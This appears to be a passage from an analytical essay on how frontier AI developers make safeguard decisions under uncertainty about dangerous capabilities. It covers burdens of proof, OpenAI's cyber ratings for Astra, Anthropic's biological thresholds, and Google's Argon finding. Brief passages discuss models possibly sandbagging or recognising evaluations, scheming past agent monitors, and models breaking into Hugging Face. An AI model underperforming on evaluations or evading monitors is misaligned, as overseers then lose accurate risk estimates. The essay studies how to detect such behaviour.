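The developer also needs a reason to think that the probability is above the cut-off. Failing to rule out a capability isn't enough, because nobody can strictly rule out hidden capabilities even in a spelling checker. Anyone who assumes that missing a dangerous capability would do enough harm can push the cut-off so low that every program needs the strongest safeguards.

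Grades can't provide this reason either. If neither dossier dominates, the probability could be anything. Evaluators who dislike estimating probabilities can instead ask whether they would expect more than one of 100 models with a record like M's to have the ability. This is easier because they only have to judge whether the probability is above 1%, and people who would never agree on whether it is 10% or 60% may all answer yes.

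### Two burdens of proof

Developers rarely publish a number for how bad it would be to miss a dangerous capability relative to applying unnecessary safeguards. They are more likely to adopt a burden of proof, a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A precautionary burden requires safeguards until someone rules the capability out, while the opposite burden requires none until someone shows that the model has it. Once someone specifies how much certainty a burden requires, it implies a judgment about how bad each error is relative to the other.

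| Safeguards apply | Cut-off | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Until people are 99% sure that the model lacks the capability | 1% | 99 times a false alarm |
| If the model more probably has the capability than not | 50% | The same as a false alarm |
| Once people are 95% sure that the model has the capability | 95% | One-nineteenth of a false alarm |

Criminal courts demand near certainty because they consider convicting an innocent person much worse than acquitting a guilty one. It is hard to think of a dangerous capability for which a needless safeguard would be 19 times as bad as a missing one.

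The burden of proof also affects who has an incentive to run good tests. A developer that wants lighter safeguards has to produce evidence that the model lacks the capability under the precautionary burden, but benefits from testing less thoroughly under the opposite one. The news site gentic.news similarly argues that gaps in measurement bias verdicts on biological thresholds towards "not crossed".

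In practice, a developer may never be able to meet the precautionary burden, because a critic can always ask for more elicitation, however many tests a model fails. Developers should therefore write down beforehand which failures, under which elicitation, would count as ruling the capability out.

### OpenAI's decisions on cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first model it had treated that way. It later treated its GPT-5.6 models as High too, but judged them to be below Critical, the highest level.

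On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

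OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. These steps fit the cost rule because OpenAI took them without deciding whether Astra was Critical. However, it gave no costs or probabilities.

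On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the material before, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In this version, Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

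Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One attack broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and another gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

The perfect ExploitBench score barely supports the verdict, since the threshold concerns unknown flaws. The expert tests come much closer to a smoking gun, but the threshold requires exploits for "many" well-protected systems, and the tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to generalise from a few successes, which seems reasonable given how different the two targets are.

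The 25 days between the two announcements show the benefit of a precautionary burden. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, Astra would have remained under the old ones for most of August, only weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic has applied a precautionary burden to its lower biological threshold since 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help that calls for ASL-3 safeguards, the stronger of its two sets at the time, so it released the model with those safeguards.

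Anthropic does decide whether a model meets the higher threshold, CB-2. It placed Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2. For Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". gentic.news reports that the company nevertheless put protective measures in place for both thresholds. If so, the CB-2 verdict did not change the protection, and the lack of clarity mattered less than it otherwise would have.

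For Mythos 5.1, the verdict rests largely on the weaknesses that MCNAIR identified, such as poor strategic judgement, which Anthropic in effect treats as failed hoop tests. These failures must be stronger evidence to justify the action than to justify the label. If there is a 10% chance that they come from poor elicitation, Anthropic can still say that the model probably falls short, but the probability of the capability could be well above a 1% cut-off.

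The wording of a threshold can also change whether safeguards are required when the danger is the same. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed its novel-weapons threshold to the replacement of scarce experts. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of being able to replace those experts and a further 2% chance of opening up some other route to a weapon. With a cut-off of 4%, only the broader wording would lead to safeguards, because it counts both routes.

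In Anthropic's defence, a narrow threshold is easier to test, and the company no longer relies on thresholds alone. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. That assessment could include the other routes, but someone would need to check that it does.

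### Google's Argon and the November models

Google's finding for Gemini 4 Argon was more guarded than OpenAI's for Astra. Google could not rule out that Argon without mitigations was "approaching" three levels, according to the safety report quoted in a review by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz. Two were critical levels, for help with serious cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information. The third concerned stealth and situational awareness. Google added mitigations in response.

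A model can approach a level without reaching it, so even a confirmed finding of this kind would not show that Argon had the capability. The finding would be useful mainly as a trigger for action. Google has added Tracked Capability Levels to its rules for this purpose, including one for stealth and situational awareness. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate mitigations when a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. Such intermediate levels give a developer options between full safeguards and none.

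The finding on stealth also changes the kind of argument Google can make. Google had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme because the model lacked either stealth or situational awareness. For Argon, Google reports a platform that monitors agents and responds to their actions, so its case depends more on whether that platform would catch a capable schemer.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI also rated Astra, but not Sol, High for AI self-improvement, and Astra is the first model with that rating that it has released outside the company. Its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model also received a Critical rating. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber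 to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classed as high-severity.

Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating for biology, but he isn't sure. Their scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and he wonders whether they recognised the tests or held back. He would worry more if OpenAI weren't already treating the models as Critical in cybersecurity. Some safeguards, such as tight security and monitoring of agents, protect against several dangers at once and so make underrating the biology risk less dangerous, but filters that block cyberattacks wouldn't stop a question about a biological virus.

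OpenAI says it is cautious because its ability to understand, align and secure its models must stay ahead of what they can do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards. Google attributes its longer reports to the speed of progress and the need for public accountability.

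### When every model passes

Critics can fairly object that a finding of "cannot rule out" stops being useful for distinguishing models once tests saturate, meaning that new models score at or near the top. If every new model passes, they all get this finding, whether they barely passed or could have done far harder tasks.

Saturation is also a problem if the burden is to show that a model has the capability, because success on easy tests doesn't show that. The choice of burden then decides whether every model gets safeguards or none does, regardless of what the models can do. Anthropic seems to be close to this position on automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* keeps the risk rating at "low" but says Anthropic holds it with noticeably less conviction, because models had saturated its best tests.

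Writing about an earlier model, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release it under ASL-3 safeguards. But he thought that the company's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Several details in his review support this:

- Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability on a test of sabotage strategy, and it had no other test to use in its place.
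- It found no explicit sandbagging in the 1,000 transcripts that it sampled, but conceded that a subtle kind could easily escape such a check.
- AISI had three working days with an early version of the model.

The later decision on Opus 5 doesn't settle whether he was right, because applying the CB-1 safeguards without a firm verdict was sensible regardless of how reliable the tests were. The prediction would matter more for CB-2, where Anthropic does rely on a verdict.

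Developers can respond to saturation with harder tests. After a perfect benchmark score, for example, OpenAI added tests with newer flaws and hardened targets. This works best in cybersecurity, because a model can attack a real browser in a laboratory without hurting anyone, but nobody can responsibly run an equivalent test with a novel pathogen.

If the burden of safeguards is small enough, developers may also decide to apply them to every new model without distinguishing between models. That is defensible when the only question is whether to use safeguards, but developers still need to know which models are more dangerous when they choose between releasing a model with safeguards and holding it back. In the invented example, the cut-off for that second choice is 45%.

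A third response is to judge all the evidence together, as Google now does for automated research and loss of control. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but "utterly fails" in one whose leaders only want to look safe. He finds the three large developers' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. A published cut-off would be such a commitment, because outsiders could then ask why a developer thought a model was below it.

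### Choosing the next test

A test is worth running before a decision only if at least one possible result would change what the developer does. The evaluators can check this in advance for M by combining each possible result with the intervals they already have. The table uses the invented costs from the three-way choice and treats the 30 new projects as independent of the earlier evidence.

| Check | Finding | Probability that M has the ability | Options that remain |
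|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% to 97% | Safeguards or holding back |
| Another easy benchmark | High score | 2% to 98% | Safeguards or holding back |
| Leak investigation | Solutions leaked | 0.5% to 41% | No safeguards or safeguards |
| Leak investigation | No leak | 36% or more | Safeguards or holding back |
| 30 new projects | M finishes at least three | 78% or more | Holding back |
| 30 new projects | M finishes none | 0.1% to 67% | All three |

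The easy benchmark can't change anything, so the evaluators should skip it. The leak investigation is the best next step because it is quick and could remove the case for holding M back. The new projects are much slower, but they are the only check in the table that could leave a single option.

If M finished none of the new projects, the evaluators would again have a wider range of options to choose from. But they would have learned that M may not need safeguards at all, which they could not say before. They might then settle the choice by narrowing their starting range of 10% to 50%, which accounts for nearly 10 decibans of the remaining uncertainty.

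If sandbagging is the main worry, Mowshowitz suggests comparing a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that need similar skills. A model that designs harmless proteins expertly but fails at a closely related dangerous task warrants closer examination. The comparison takes little work because the scores usually exist already. A gap doesn't prove sandbagging, though, since developers may have removed dangerous material from the training data or trained the model to refuse.

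The developer can also take precautions before it finishes testing. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while it was still evaluating the model, which made the extra weeks of testing much less dangerous. This is possible because a company can relax its internal controls later. It can't take back a model once strangers have downloaded it, so a downloadable release should come after the tests.

### What to record

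Some decisions made under uncertainty will turn out badly, and people will want to know whether the evaluators reasoned badly or were unlucky. They can find out only if the evaluators wrote down their reasoning at the time. For M, the record could look like this.

| Entry | Model M |
|---|---|
| Claim | M finishes at least one in ten new projects of two to five days, with no internet access and 100 million tokens per attempt |
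| Grades | F1 strong, A2 moderate, F2 and A1 weak |
| Dropped item | F3, because it reuses F2's tasks |
| Changed grade | A1, from moderate to weak, because the trial measured help to staff |
| Rule used | Dominance, with equal weights within a grade: for the claim |
| Other rules | Strongest item and levelwise tallying: for. Simple tally: tie. Intervals: open |
| If the solutions leaked | Against the claim under all of these rules |
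| Costs | Harm 100; safeguards 1, preventing 80%; holding back 10 |
| Action | Add safeguards now, and postpone release until the leak investigation is over |

A critic should read the changed grade first. Neither dossier dominated while A1 was graded moderate, so the evaluators produced their verdict by lowering that grade. They had a good reason to lower it, but they also knew what the effect would be, and a reader who sees only the final grades couldn't suspect that this knowledge had influenced them.

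Listing the results under other rules protects against a similar temptation, to report only the rule that makes the claim look secure. Levelwise tallying does so here, but the simple tally is a tie, and the result under every rule changes if there was a leak.

Developers already publish parts of such a record. For each danger, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results counted. The separation would be more convincing if OpenAI made it before running the tests, because a developer that sorts the results afterwards could move an inconvenient result to the second list.

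The record also needs dates, since tests change after a decision. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model has to know which versions each model was tested on.
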